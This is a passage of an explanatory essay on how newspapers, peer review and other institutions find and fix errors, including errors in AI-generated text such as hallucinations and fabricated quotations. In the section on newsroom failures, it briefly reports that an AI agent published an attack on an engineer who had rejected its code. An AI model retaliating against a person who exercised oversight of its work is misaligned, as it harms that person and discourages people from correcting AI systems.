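# How institutions correct errors in AI-generated knowledge

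## What it takes for an institution to correct its own errors

Institutions that publish knowledge also publish errors. Newspapers misdate events, scientific journals print miscalculated results, and encyclopedias copy mistakes from the books they rely on. Self-correction is an institution's tendency to find and fix errors in what it has published or accepted, and newspapers, journals and Wikipedia have each built procedures for it over many years. AI systems now write an encyclopedia (Grokipedia), draft Community Notes for the social network X, answer people's questions, look for errors in research papers and run research projects. The open question is what will find and fix AI's mistakes when AI produces much of what people read.

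The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that truth tends to lose a completely free contest of information unless networks invest in strong "self-correcting mechanisms" (quoted in Goodreads, *Nexus Quotes*).

### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

Most of these AI systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text that produces text in reply to a request. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the statistical patterns of the training text. They then refine it in post-training, using further examples and scores for its answers, so that it follows instructions and works as an assistant.

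Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a person's name or career gives no clue to the date. The model can learn a birthday only from sentences that state it, and for most people those are rare or missing. The researchers prove that a model's rate of false output after pretraining is, roughly, at least twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting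 valid statements from invalid ones. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this means that if 20 percent appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20 percent wrong. The sentences containing the wrong dates will still be well formed, so an editor who has learned to distrust clumsy writing will get no warning.

Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Human ratings also encourage guessing, because developers train models on raters' preferences and, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points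 out, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

It is less clear how much better training could reduce false output. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes both a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input and evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. These findings are compatible. Falsehoods may become rarer and models may flag more of them, but someone will still have to catch the rest.

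### One false date in four steps

Suppose an AI-written encyclopedia article says that the Ostley Bridge, an invented example, opened on 3 May 1887, when the true year is 1889. Fully correcting the mistake takes four steps: noticing that the date may be wrong, deciding whether it is, fixing the article, and getting the correction to those who reused the date.

Detecting an error requires a reader who has another source for the fact and a way to report the error, such as a button or an address. For example, an article might date a bridge to 1887, and a thousand people might read it with no reason to doubt the date before a retired engineer who lives nearby remembers a different year on the plaque.

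Next, someone has to decide whether the engineer is right, since plaques can be wrong too. An editor looks up the local newspaper for May 1889 and finds a report of the ceremony. The model that wrote the article might well have produced 1887 again if the editor had asked it. If the standard of proof is so low that editors accept every complaint, they will replace some true dates with false ones, but demanding documents for everything will leave many errors uncorrected.

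Repairing the error requires a person or program with both permission to edit the page and time to do it, even if only one digit has to change. The editor must also decide whether to leave a visible note. Without one, a reader who saw 1887 last week has no way to learn that the date has changed.

By then a tourist website, a school worksheet and the training text of another AI system all repeat the false year, and the editor's change doesn't correct them. Propagation is the spread of an error, or of its correction, to the works and systems that reuse the original. In this case the error began spreading months before the correction did. The copies can even undo the correction, because a later editor who finds three sources for 1887 and one for 1889 may change the page back.

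If each of the four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, only 41 percent of errors are fully corrected. Perfect detection would raise that to only 51 percent. Cheap AI checkers that only find errors therefore help less than their detection rates suggest, unless deciding, repairing and carrying also improve.

### Detection rate, false alarms and time to correction

The detection rate is the share of errors that a checker or procedure finds. It is hard to measure in ordinary use because nobody knows how many errors were missed. Researchers measure it with planted-error experiments, in which they insert known errors and count how many the checkers find.

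A false alarm is a correct statement wrongly flagged as an error. Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm an editor, because correct statements usually far outnumber false ones. Suppose 20 statements in a batch of 1,000 are false, and a checker finds 70 percent of the errors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct statements. It flags 14 real errors and 49 correct statements. At ten minutes per flag, the editor spends ten and a half hours reviewing all 63 flags to confirm the 14 errors.

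Time to correction runs from an error's publication to its repair, so it includes the time before anyone noticed the error. Published averages tend to be too low because they leave out errors that haven't been corrected yet.

That omission matters because of a simple relation, which queueing theorists know as Little's law. In a steady state,

uncorrected errors outstanding = errors added per day × mean days to correction.

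If a publisher adds 50 errors a day, and its editors fix half of them in 2 days and the other half in 200, then 5,050 errors are outstanding at any time. The quick half accounts for 50 of these (25 × 2) and the slow half for 5,000 (25 × 200), or 99 percent. Halving the correction time for the slow half would remove 2,500 outstanding errors, while doing the same for the quick half would remove only 25. The median correction time would hide this backlog. If 51 percent of errors were fixed in 2 days, the median would be 2 days even though the rest took 200.

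In the formula, outstanding errors also rise in proportion to volume. If a publisher produces ten times as much, with the same error rate and the same time to fix each error, it will have ten times as many outstanding errors. Fixes will probably take longer if the number of editors stays the same. If some errors are never fixed, the total never levels off. One permanent error a day adds 365 a year for as long as the publisher keeps publishing.

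### What a second checker adds

The obvious remedy is more checkers. If n checkers work independently and find shares p1, p2, ..., pn of the errors, then together they find

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn).

If three checkers each find 30 percent of errors and make their mistakes independently, together they find about 66 percent, since all three miss the same error 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Three copies of one checker all find the same errors, so together they still find 30 percent. A check is independent if the person or system doing it does not share mistakes with the author or the other checkers. Separate ownership or a different brand name does not establish independence.

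Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out the case of two checkers that wrongly accept shares m1 and m2 of the false claims put to them. With ρ for the correlation between their mistakes, the share of false claims that both accept is

m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2)).

If one checker misses 10 percent of false claims and another independently misses 5 percent, 0.5 percent will get past both. If the weaker checker misses everything the better one misses, 5 percent will get past both, and the weaker checker adds nothing. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the text outputs of open-weight models (models that anyone can download). If the checkers' misses had the same correlation, 2.1 percent of false claims would get past both, about four times the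 rate for independent checkers.

Choosing models from different developers helped less than one might hope. With one simple statistical tool for reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing across model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another such tool, the share rose slightly.

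Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did no better than its best single member. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a minority of people would defend. Although the votes are still not independent, this choice of items makes the panel look worse than it would on plain matters of fact.

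In mathematics, where answers are firmer, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems. This is 5.2 percent of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models would predict 2.3 percent. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, and a few such errors would matter among only 17 cases. Still, a vote among the 67 models could not have corrected an answer that all of them got wrong. Using better models doesn't seem to remove the overlap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

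People are not fully independent either, though Kohli's measure was higher for human annotators, at between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Talking to each other may make the problem worse. In Kevin Zollman's network models, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), a community can settle on a wrong hypothesis more readily when everyone hears from everyone than when each member hears from two neighbours. Later modellers found that the effect fades in larger groups, so it is a possibility, not a general rule.

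### Philosophers and sociologists on self-correction

The idea that a method of inquiry can correct its own mistakes goes back at least to the nineteenth century. Its best-known advocate, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, granted that a scientific conclusion may be wrong at any given stage, but held that "the further application of the same method must correct the error". Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, defends a version of this idea based on severe testing, in which a claim earns belief by passing a test that would very probably have exposed an error if there were one. Peirce had little respect for accepting a claim merely because nothing has yet turned up against it. Similarly, a lack of corrections to an encyclopedia page is evidence of its accuracy only to the extent that someone would probably have noticed a mistake.

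The philosopher Larry Laudan thought Peirce had promised much more than he delivered. In *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, Laudan distinguishes the power to reject a false theory from the power to find a truer one. Repeated sampling has both. Someone who estimates the share of wrong dates in an archive from 50 entries can draw 500 more, and the estimate will tend to move towards the truth. But refuting a theory does not produce its successor, and the next candidate may be no closer to the truth. Mayo replies that a method with a high chance of exposing its own wrong conclusions already does valuable correcting. Both points seem right, with Mayo's applying to detecting an error and Laudan's to replacing it. The engineer could show from the plaque alone that 1887 was wrong, but the editor needed the newspaper to be confident of 1889. Where no such source exists,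 the best available repair is to take the claim down.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that science corrects its errors because of how scientists organise their work. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton 1942) lists four norms, including organised scepticism, which requires scientists to suspend judgement and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, whoever holds them. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought they were kept honest by the scrutiny of fellow experts who could check their results. This is encouraging for AI, since it suggests that a fallible author can do reliable work inside a sufficiently sceptical institution. But Merton also believed that fraud in science was virtually absent, which now looks wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scientists repeat only some experiments and take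 many results on trust, and that Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism stood for twelve years. Merton himself noted that scrutiny weakens when experts deal mainly with lay people who cannot check their work, and most users of an AI assistant are in that position.

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), the philosopher of science Helen Longino names four conditions for criticism to work. A community needs recognised venues for criticism. It needs uptake, meaning that its beliefs change over time in response to critics. It needs public standards, so that critics and authors can argue about the same thing and the community can set aside objections that are irrelevant to its goals. It also needs equality of intellectual authority, which Longino later qualified as "tempered", meaning that nobody may shut out a point of view by power alone,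 but a critic can lose standing by failing to engage with replies.

A complaints form alone does not meet these conditions. It gives critics a venue, but there is no uptake if editors never act on the complaints. Under tempered equality, the engineer's objection could count against a large company's model, and editors could stop listening to a checker, human or machine, that keeps raising false alarms and never answers for them. Longino, though, is concerned with what members of a community come to believe through their own exchanges. A community could meet all four conditions and correct the Ostley Bridge article within a day, but still leave the date 1887 uncorrected on the school worksheet.

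## Newspapers: editing, complaints and published corrections

Newspapers do most of their checking before they publish a story. After that, they rely on other people to notice errors, and the people named in the story are usually best placed to do so.

### From the reporter's notes to the correction notice

Suppose a local paper covers repairs to the Ostley Bridge. The county engineer tells the reporter that the work will cost £14 million, and the reporter types £4 million. An editor reads the draft and asks what supports its main claims. A copy editor then checks the spelling, names, arithmetic and anything that might be libellous. But neither editor heard the interview, and £4 million is a plausible price for bridge repairs, so the error will get through unless someone compares the figure with the notes. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports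 that American papers have traditionally had at least two full-time editors check each story, while European reporters tend to review each other's work.

Many papers did less of this checking once they began publishing online. In Nieman Reports, Scott Maier, who studies news accuracy at the University of Oregon, describes a survey of 155 US newspapers conducted around 2009. Only half always copy-edited the stories they posted online, and a quarter of the larger papers never did.

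The engineer sees the figure and calls the paper, where someone has to decide who is right. The reporter's notes are good evidence because the reporter made them before anyone disputed the figure. If the figure in the notes is 14, the decision takes a minute. The paper then changes the story and attaches a notice telling earlier readers what was wrong. The Open Notebook's *How to Handle a Mistake* (2021) describes how High Country News, a magazine about the American West, handled one of its errors by fixing the text at once and adding a note at the bottom. Other outlets "scrub" their mistakes, removing a faulty story without explanation.

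Press regulators and the courts put some outside pressure on newspapers to correct errors. The Swiss Press Council's guidelines require journalists to correct any article that proves wholly or partly false, and the Italian journalists' association has a similar rule. Yet Porlezza and colleagues report that Swiss and Italian newspapers had no corrections columns. Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation can require a member newspaper to publish a correction, but newspapers choose whether to join. The United States has no national press regulator. People can sue for defamation over false statements that damage their reputations, and in many places a prompt correction reduces what the publisher has to pay. This gives editors a strong reason to correct a false accusation of theft, but almost no reason to correct an error that damages no one's reputation, such as the wrong price for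 a bridge.

### Who has a reason to complain

The engineer calls because the wrong figure will cause trouble at the next council meeting. If the story had instead got the bridge's opening year wrong, probably nobody would have called, because the mistake wouldn't have harmed anyone in the story. The same is true of mistakes about the dead, distant places and national statistics, and of mistakes that flatter the person quoted.

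Even people with reason to complain usually don't. In Maier's surveys, only about one in ten of those who found an error told the newspaper. Many thought the error was too small to matter. Others thought a correction would do little good, or feared that the paper would retaliate.

Journalists have their own reasons not to look for errors. Porlezza and colleagues compare the reporter's position to a prisoner's dilemma, because reporters who correct all their mistakes look worse than colleagues who correct none, although everyone would gain if all reporters corrected theirs. In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman, who handled readers' complaints, found hundreds of unanswered correction requests, a few dating back to 2004. The ombudsman noted that reporters and editors could ignore such requests with little consequence, and that performance reviews didn't usually consider corrections.

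### How many errors newspapers correct

To measure the errors, Maier and Philip Meyer, another journalism researcher, collected local news and feature stories from 22 US newspapers and sent each story, with a questionnaire, to a person named in it who had first-hand knowledge of the events. They mailed nothing until they had a newspaper's full sample, so that its reporters wouldn't know anyone was checking. Maier's main paper, from 2005, covers 14 of the newspapers. The people who replied found at least one error in 61 percent of the stories, and an average of 1.36 errors per story, according to a table that Stray reproduces from the paper.

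The 61 percent includes factual errors, such as a wrong name, number or quotation, and subjective ones, such as a missing fact the source considered essential. Porlezza and colleagues separated the two when they repeated the survey in Switzerland and Italy in 2008.

| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Stories sent out | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
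| Replies | 3,287 (68%) | 504 (50%) | 154 (15%) |
| Stories with a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Stories with a subjective error | 46.5% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Average severity of factual errors (1 = minor, 7 = major) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The Italian response rate is too low to support many conclusions. The Swiss figure is more reliable, but it doesn't show that Swiss papers are less accurate. Swiss sources reported more errors but rated them as less serious, so they may have been stricter. In both countries, the most common factual complaints were about quotations and headlines. Wrong names bothered people more but were much rarer.

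For the follow-up, Maier checked whether ten US newspapers had published corrections to stories that sources had marked as factually wrong. Slate reports that sources had found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, that the newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9 percent, and that the best newspaper had corrected 4.2 percent. Corrections seemed more common for front-page stories and for stories with many errors, but Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) points out that 23 cases were too few to be sure.

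Most sources did not report the errors to the newspaper, but the larger obstacle to correction at these papers was what happened after a source complained. The 130 sources who said they had told the newspaper got only four corrections, a rate of 3.1 percent. The other 1,090 stories got 19, or 1.7 percent. If all 1,220 sources had complained with the same success, the newspapers would have corrected about 38 stories instead of 23. With only four corrections to go on, the true rate could easily be double, but even then more than nine in ten complaints would not have led to a correction. The reason is unclear, though Maier suggests that some sources may not have known whom to tell, and that some reporters may have ignored the complaints or disagreed with them.

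The main weakness of Maier's method is its assumption that the sources were right. For *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) had put the same kind of complaint to the reporters. Sources for 270 stories in two San Jose newspapers claimed 200 errors in the text, and the reporters disputed 78 percent of the claims. They rejected nearly all the complaints about emphasis, omissions and quotations, but accepted 46 percent of those about plain facts. If only 46 percent of Maier's 1,220 stories were really wrong, the newspapers would have corrected 23 of about 561, or 4 percent. The true share of wrong stories might be even lower, because Maier's surveys treated misquotations as factual errors and Tillinghast did not. On the other hand, reporters over 35 accepted 40 percent of all claims and younger ones only 14 percent, which suggests that some denials came from inexperience or worry about their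 jobs.

Researchers in a small Irish study avoided the dispute by checking the facts directly. Porlezza and colleagues report that the researchers found errors in 29 of 54 newspaper items, which is close to the rate sources report. They also surveyed 134 sources, only 3.4 percent of whom rated the errors they had found as serious. So the typical uncorrected error is probably real and minor.

All these counts are old. The Swiss and Italian survey seems to be the latest large one, and nobody appears to have repeated Maier's follow-up for the web, where changing a story takes almost no effort. An essay on press freedom and mistakes, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2024, also seems to misreport Maier's numbers. It gives 11 percent as the share of flawed stories that newspapers corrected, but that looks like the share of sources who complained.

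The number of corrections a newspaper prints is a poor guide to its accuracy. The New York Times printed about one a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was publishing a phone number and an email address for complaints. Slate argues that the increase reflects better reporting of errors, not worse journalism. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, and more careless journalism is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

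### What a correction does to readers

Editors also worry that admitting a mistake will lose them readers' trust. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 2,862 people in the United States. Everyone saw a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The researchers adapted the report from a real story that the CBC and The New York Times had both retracted. Participants then saw a second feed with the CBC's retraction, a critic's tweet questioning the story, both, or neither.

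Of people who saw the CBC's retraction, 19.0 percent believed that a Canadian had become an executioner, compared with 53.2 percent of those who saw the critic's tweet and 63.3 percent of those who saw neither. Trust in the CBC fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale after the retraction. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in accurate belief was more than seven times the loss of trust (0.91 against 0.12).

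Trust also fell when the CBC kept quiet. The critic's tweet alone lowered it by 0.06 points, and the tweet followed by the CBC's retraction lowered it by 0.14. An outlet that already faces public criticism therefore loses about 0.08 points more by admitting the error. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Gillmor, 2023), a commentary by one of the experimenters, argues that journalists should accept the short-term loss because informing the audience correctly matters more. The figures make that position easy to hold, at least for a story like this one.

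Oddly, seeing both the CBC's retraction and the critic's tweet improved people's beliefs less than seeing the retraction alone, perhaps because the tweet was confusing. The critic only asked why anyone had published such an unreliable source, while the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short. The experiment therefore partly compared two wordings, and it provides little evidence about third parties who state the error outright, as crowd-written notes on social media posts often do. The researchers also used a single story, from an outlet that many Americans don't know well, and measured trust immediately afterwards. Trust fell most among people who trusted the media most, which is a problem for newspapers that depend on loyal subscribers.

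Newspapers may lose less trust after a correction if they explain why corrections are valuable. *Explain Yourself* (de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn, 2026) tested this by giving 178 people science and technology news with or without a correction, and with or without such an explanation. Corrections lowered readers' opinion of the author's expertise. Explanations raised trust in the article and its author, and offset some of the damage to trust in journalism. Each group had only about 45 people, so the experiment needs to be repeated before newsrooms rely on the result.

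Nearly a fifth of the people who read the CBC's retraction still believed the claim. Some may have reasoned that bad reporting doesn't prove a story false. Psychologists have also documented a more general tendency, called the continued influence effect, to keep relying on information after its source has withdrawn it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks has shut down because of dead fish, and that a company had dumped toxic chemicals. They then read that there is no evidence against the company. Many still agree that the company should take responsibility.

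One explanation is that readers build a mental model of what happened, in which each event has a cause. Retracting the claim that chemicals killed the fish leaves the deaths unexplained, and a retracted explanation can still seem better than none. On this account, a correction should say what did kill the fish, if anyone knows. The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Did he or didn't he?*, researchers told participants, among other things, that a man named John had had an affair, and later retracted that claim for some of them. Across three experiments, they found only mixed evidence that the retracted claim still affected people's impressions of John.

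### Three newsroom failures with AI

When newsrooms began to publish text from language models, the first errors to attract attention were easy for readers to check. In January 2023 the technology site CNET paused its use of AI after publishing financial guides with wrong formulas and calculations. One gave the interest earned in a year on $10,000 at 3 percent as $10,300 instead of $300. Journalists at another site exposed the errors about two months after CNET had started publishing the guides. CNET then reviewed all 77 and corrected more than half. According to the Knight essay, the newspaper company Gannett also had to pause its AI sports reports after some appeared with blank template fields in place of the teams' mascots.

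The failures of 2026 were harder to see. On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent and then found that the agent had published an attack on him. The article included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. Shambaugh pointed this out in a public post, which Techdirt reproduces. He added that Ars Technica had never contacted him, and a phone call before publication might have prevented the error.

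Ars Technica corrected the error quickly. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* says that a first retraction notice appeared the same Friday, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says that the article came down two days later. Ars Technica replaced the text with an apology from its editor-in-chief. Its *Editor’s Note* (2026) says that the site had reviewed its recent work and found no other problems. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that the site dismissed the reporter soon afterwards. The reporter, who had been working with a fever, had used an experimental AI tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material", according to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars Technica already had a written policy on AI, but nothing in its editing process enforced it.

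The New York Times took longer, 17 days, to correct a quotation fabricated by AI. On 14 April 2026 it quoted the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. The quotation also ran in print, on page A7, as Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes. On 15 April a reader who had searched the March speeches and not found the quotation asked the reporter on Bluesky where it came from. The Times corrected the article on 1 May.

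The eventual correction was a good one. In the note, reproduced by Willison (2026), the Times said that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked it. The paper replaced the false quotation with a real one from a speech in April. It is less clear what changed afterwards. Pugliese reports in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* that the Times sent its freelancers a reminder of its AI policy. But the paper described the memo as a periodic reminder, and the article was by its own Canada bureau chief, not a freelancer.

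In both cases, someone outside the newsroom caught the error. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, includes several other cases in which publications ran AI-written articles under the names of invented freelancers. The magazine Wired and the Mississippi Free Press found nothing wrong with the articles during editing and became suspicious only when the name on an invoice didn't match the byline. The list can include only cases that someone caught, so it can't show how many others are still online.

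### Why a fabricated quotation is hard to check

When the county engineer disputes the £4 million, the editor can look at the reporter's notes. If a model has made up a quotation, there are no notes or recording to check, because nobody said the words. The editor can only search for them, and failing to find them proves little unless the editor knows where they should be. The words attributed to Shambaugh were supposed to be from a blog, so checking one page settled the matter. For Poilievre, someone had to go through a month of speeches. Had the reporter attributed the words to a private phone call, the editor would have had nothing to search, only conflicting accounts from Poilievre and the reporter.

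An invented quotation is hard to detect from its wording. A model that summarises a politician's views accurately will produce a sentence the politician might well have said, so it won't surprise an editor who knows the subject. The person quoted is therefore best placed to notice the error, as in Maier's surveys, and the same weakness applies. Shambaugh had a blog, and reporters were already following the story, but a shopkeeper quoted once in a local paper might never see the article, and people who have died can't check what is attributed to them.

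A fabricated quotation is also harder to correct than a misheard one, because there is no correct version to print. The editor has to find a different quotation, as the Times did, or withdraw the passage. Ars Technica withdrew the whole article.

### Whether newsrooms need to inspect their AI tools

The Knight essay argues that a free press must be able to find, explain and fix its own mistakes, and that AI tools threaten this ability. Reporters can't work out why a model failed if they don't know what data it was trained on, how its developer tested it or who is responsible for fixing it. They may also accept its suggested wording and summaries without noticing how much judgement they have handed over. The essay argues that news organisations should understand their AI systems well enough to change them, reject them or build their own. It acknowledges that this favours rich organisations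 such as The New York Times and The Washington Post, since few small newsrooms can afford to build AI tools.

The cases support only part of this. Neither Ars Technica nor the Times needed to see inside a model to prevent its error. A simple program could have searched Shambaugh's public blog, or transcripts of Poilievre's speeches, for each quotation and flagged any it didn't find. The Times is one of the essay's two examples of an organisation with the means to build its own tools, yet its reporter failed to check the quotation, a reader's question brought no quick correction, and the paper took more than two weeks to correct the article.

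The argument is stronger once a first error has been found. An editor who learns that a tool has invented one quotation will want to know which other articles it was used on. If the newsroom has kept the source text, the instructions to the tool and the tool's output, the editor can check those articles first and see whether the tool invents words often or has done it once. Without such records, the editor has to recheck every quotation or trust each reporter's memory. A newsroom can keep them for a commercial model too, if reporters use it through a system the newsroom controls rather than private accounts. The records would replace some of what the reporter's notebook used to supply. They would not help with freelancers with invented identities, who use their own tools and send in only the finished article. An editor needs to check who those writers are, preferably before they ask for payment.

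Another concern in the essay is old mistakes in the news archives that developers use to train models. One widely used collection contains 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. If papers of that period corrected errors as rarely as Maier found, most errors in such archives carry no correction. According to the essay, a model is unlikely to repeat any single error because it learns from many sources. The risk is greater for a fact that appears in only one or two local stories, such as the cost of repairing a bridge, because the model may have no other source for it.

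## Peer review: what human referees catch before publication

Scientific journals also do most of their checking before publication, but they leave much of it to people outside the journal. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to researchers who know the subject, called referees or reviewers, and uses their reports to decide whether to publish it. Several journals have tested their referees by planting errors in manuscripts, so estimates of the share of errors caught are better for referees than for newspaper editors.

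### From submission to decision

The editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it without consulting anyone else. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports that editors at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, rejected 60 percent of 327 manuscripts at this stage.

For the rest, the editor needs two or three referees, and finding them can take many requests. The Transmitter's *Lack of reviewers threatens robustness of neuroscience literature* describes a survey of editors at major neuroscience journals, where researchers agree to only 20 to 50 percent of review requests. The article estimates that a paper often has well under 50 potential referees.

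*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) advises referees to sort a paper's flaws into fatal, major and minor. Rewriting can't repair a fatal flaw. The authors must fix major flaws, such as conclusions that the data don't support, but may leave minor ones, such as clumsy writing. A referee who is unsure about the statistics can ask the editor to bring in a specialist.

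The authors then revise the manuscript and answer the reports, sometimes more than once, and the editor decides whether to publish. Editors and referees sometimes have different priorities. Del Mar and Hoffmann cite a survey in which more than 200 referees ranked assessing the risk of bias and checking that the conclusions match the results as their most important tasks. The 171 editors ranked both much lower and mainly wanted to know whether the topic was important and whether the referee recommended publication.

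Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers in large batches. ICML, one of the biggest, received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 26.6 percent, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Its 17,886 reviewers included authors who had to review other people's papers to submit their own.

### What referees rarely check

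Suppose an engineer studying rust in the Ostley Bridge types a gauge reading of 14 into a spreadsheet as 4, then submits a paper based on the data. The averages, tables and graphs all use the wrong number, so they agree with one another. Referees see the manuscript but rarely the gauge readings, and they don't usually rerun the analysis.

Referees often couldn't reproduce a paper's results even if they tried. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 percent. The other results aren't necessarily wrong, since nobody can rerun an analysis without the data and code, but a referee trying to check them before publication would probably have had the same difficulty.

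Referees may also skip parts of the manuscript. ICML expected its reviewers to read the full body of each paper but not necessarily the appendices, where authors often put proofs and experimental details. Reference lists get little attention too. GPTZero, a Canadian startup, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another large machine learning conference, and reported hundreds of AI-invented citations in at least 53 of them. According to Fortune (2026), at least three reviewers had read each paper. These reviewers probably didn't check the citations, since confirming that a cited paper exists takes a minute and no expertise.

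### Planted errors at the BMJ

The most detailed evidence on error detection comes from the BMJ, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 of the journal's reviewers agreed to take part, and all received the first paper. One group then attended a full day of training, another received a self-taught package by post, and a control group got neither. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third some months later.

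*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent. They found about one of the five minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022). They most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning participants to treatments, and were worse at noticing errors about the context of the study.

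| | Control | Self-taught package | Training day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Reviewers recommending rejection of the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. By the third paper the difference had shrunk, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the reviewers' first scores. The effect on verdicts seems to have lasted longer, since 91 percent of the self-taught group still recommended rejecting the third paper, against 74 percent of the control group. Perhaps the package made reviewers stricter without making them much more observant. About four in five reviewers in each training group had expected their reviews to improve. *Why training and specialization is needed for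 peer review* cites a survey in which 68 percent of referees thought formal training would help.

The counts may understate how many errors the reviewers could have found, because some probably stopped once they had seen enough to reject the paper. Del Mar and Hoffmann recommend stopping when a flaw is fatal. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from an earlier BMJ test described listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editor wished. But stopping early can't explain the whole shortfall, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop and still found fewer errors than those who recommended it. Fewer than 40 percent of them noticed the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection.

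Other features of the experiment probably made the reviewers look better at finding errors than they usually are. They had volunteered and knew the papers were part of a study. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the averages for the later papers come from a somewhat better group.

Fiona Godlee and colleagues published the earlier BMJ test in 1998. They sent 420 reviewers one manuscript containing eight deliberate errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) describes how Godlee's team hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. A further group received the manuscript in the usual way, without knowing about the study. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more on one or two, and many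 on none.

These papers contained planted errors and were worse than most that the BMJ sends out for review, but referees don't seem to do better with shortcomings that weren't planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

### One review in 79

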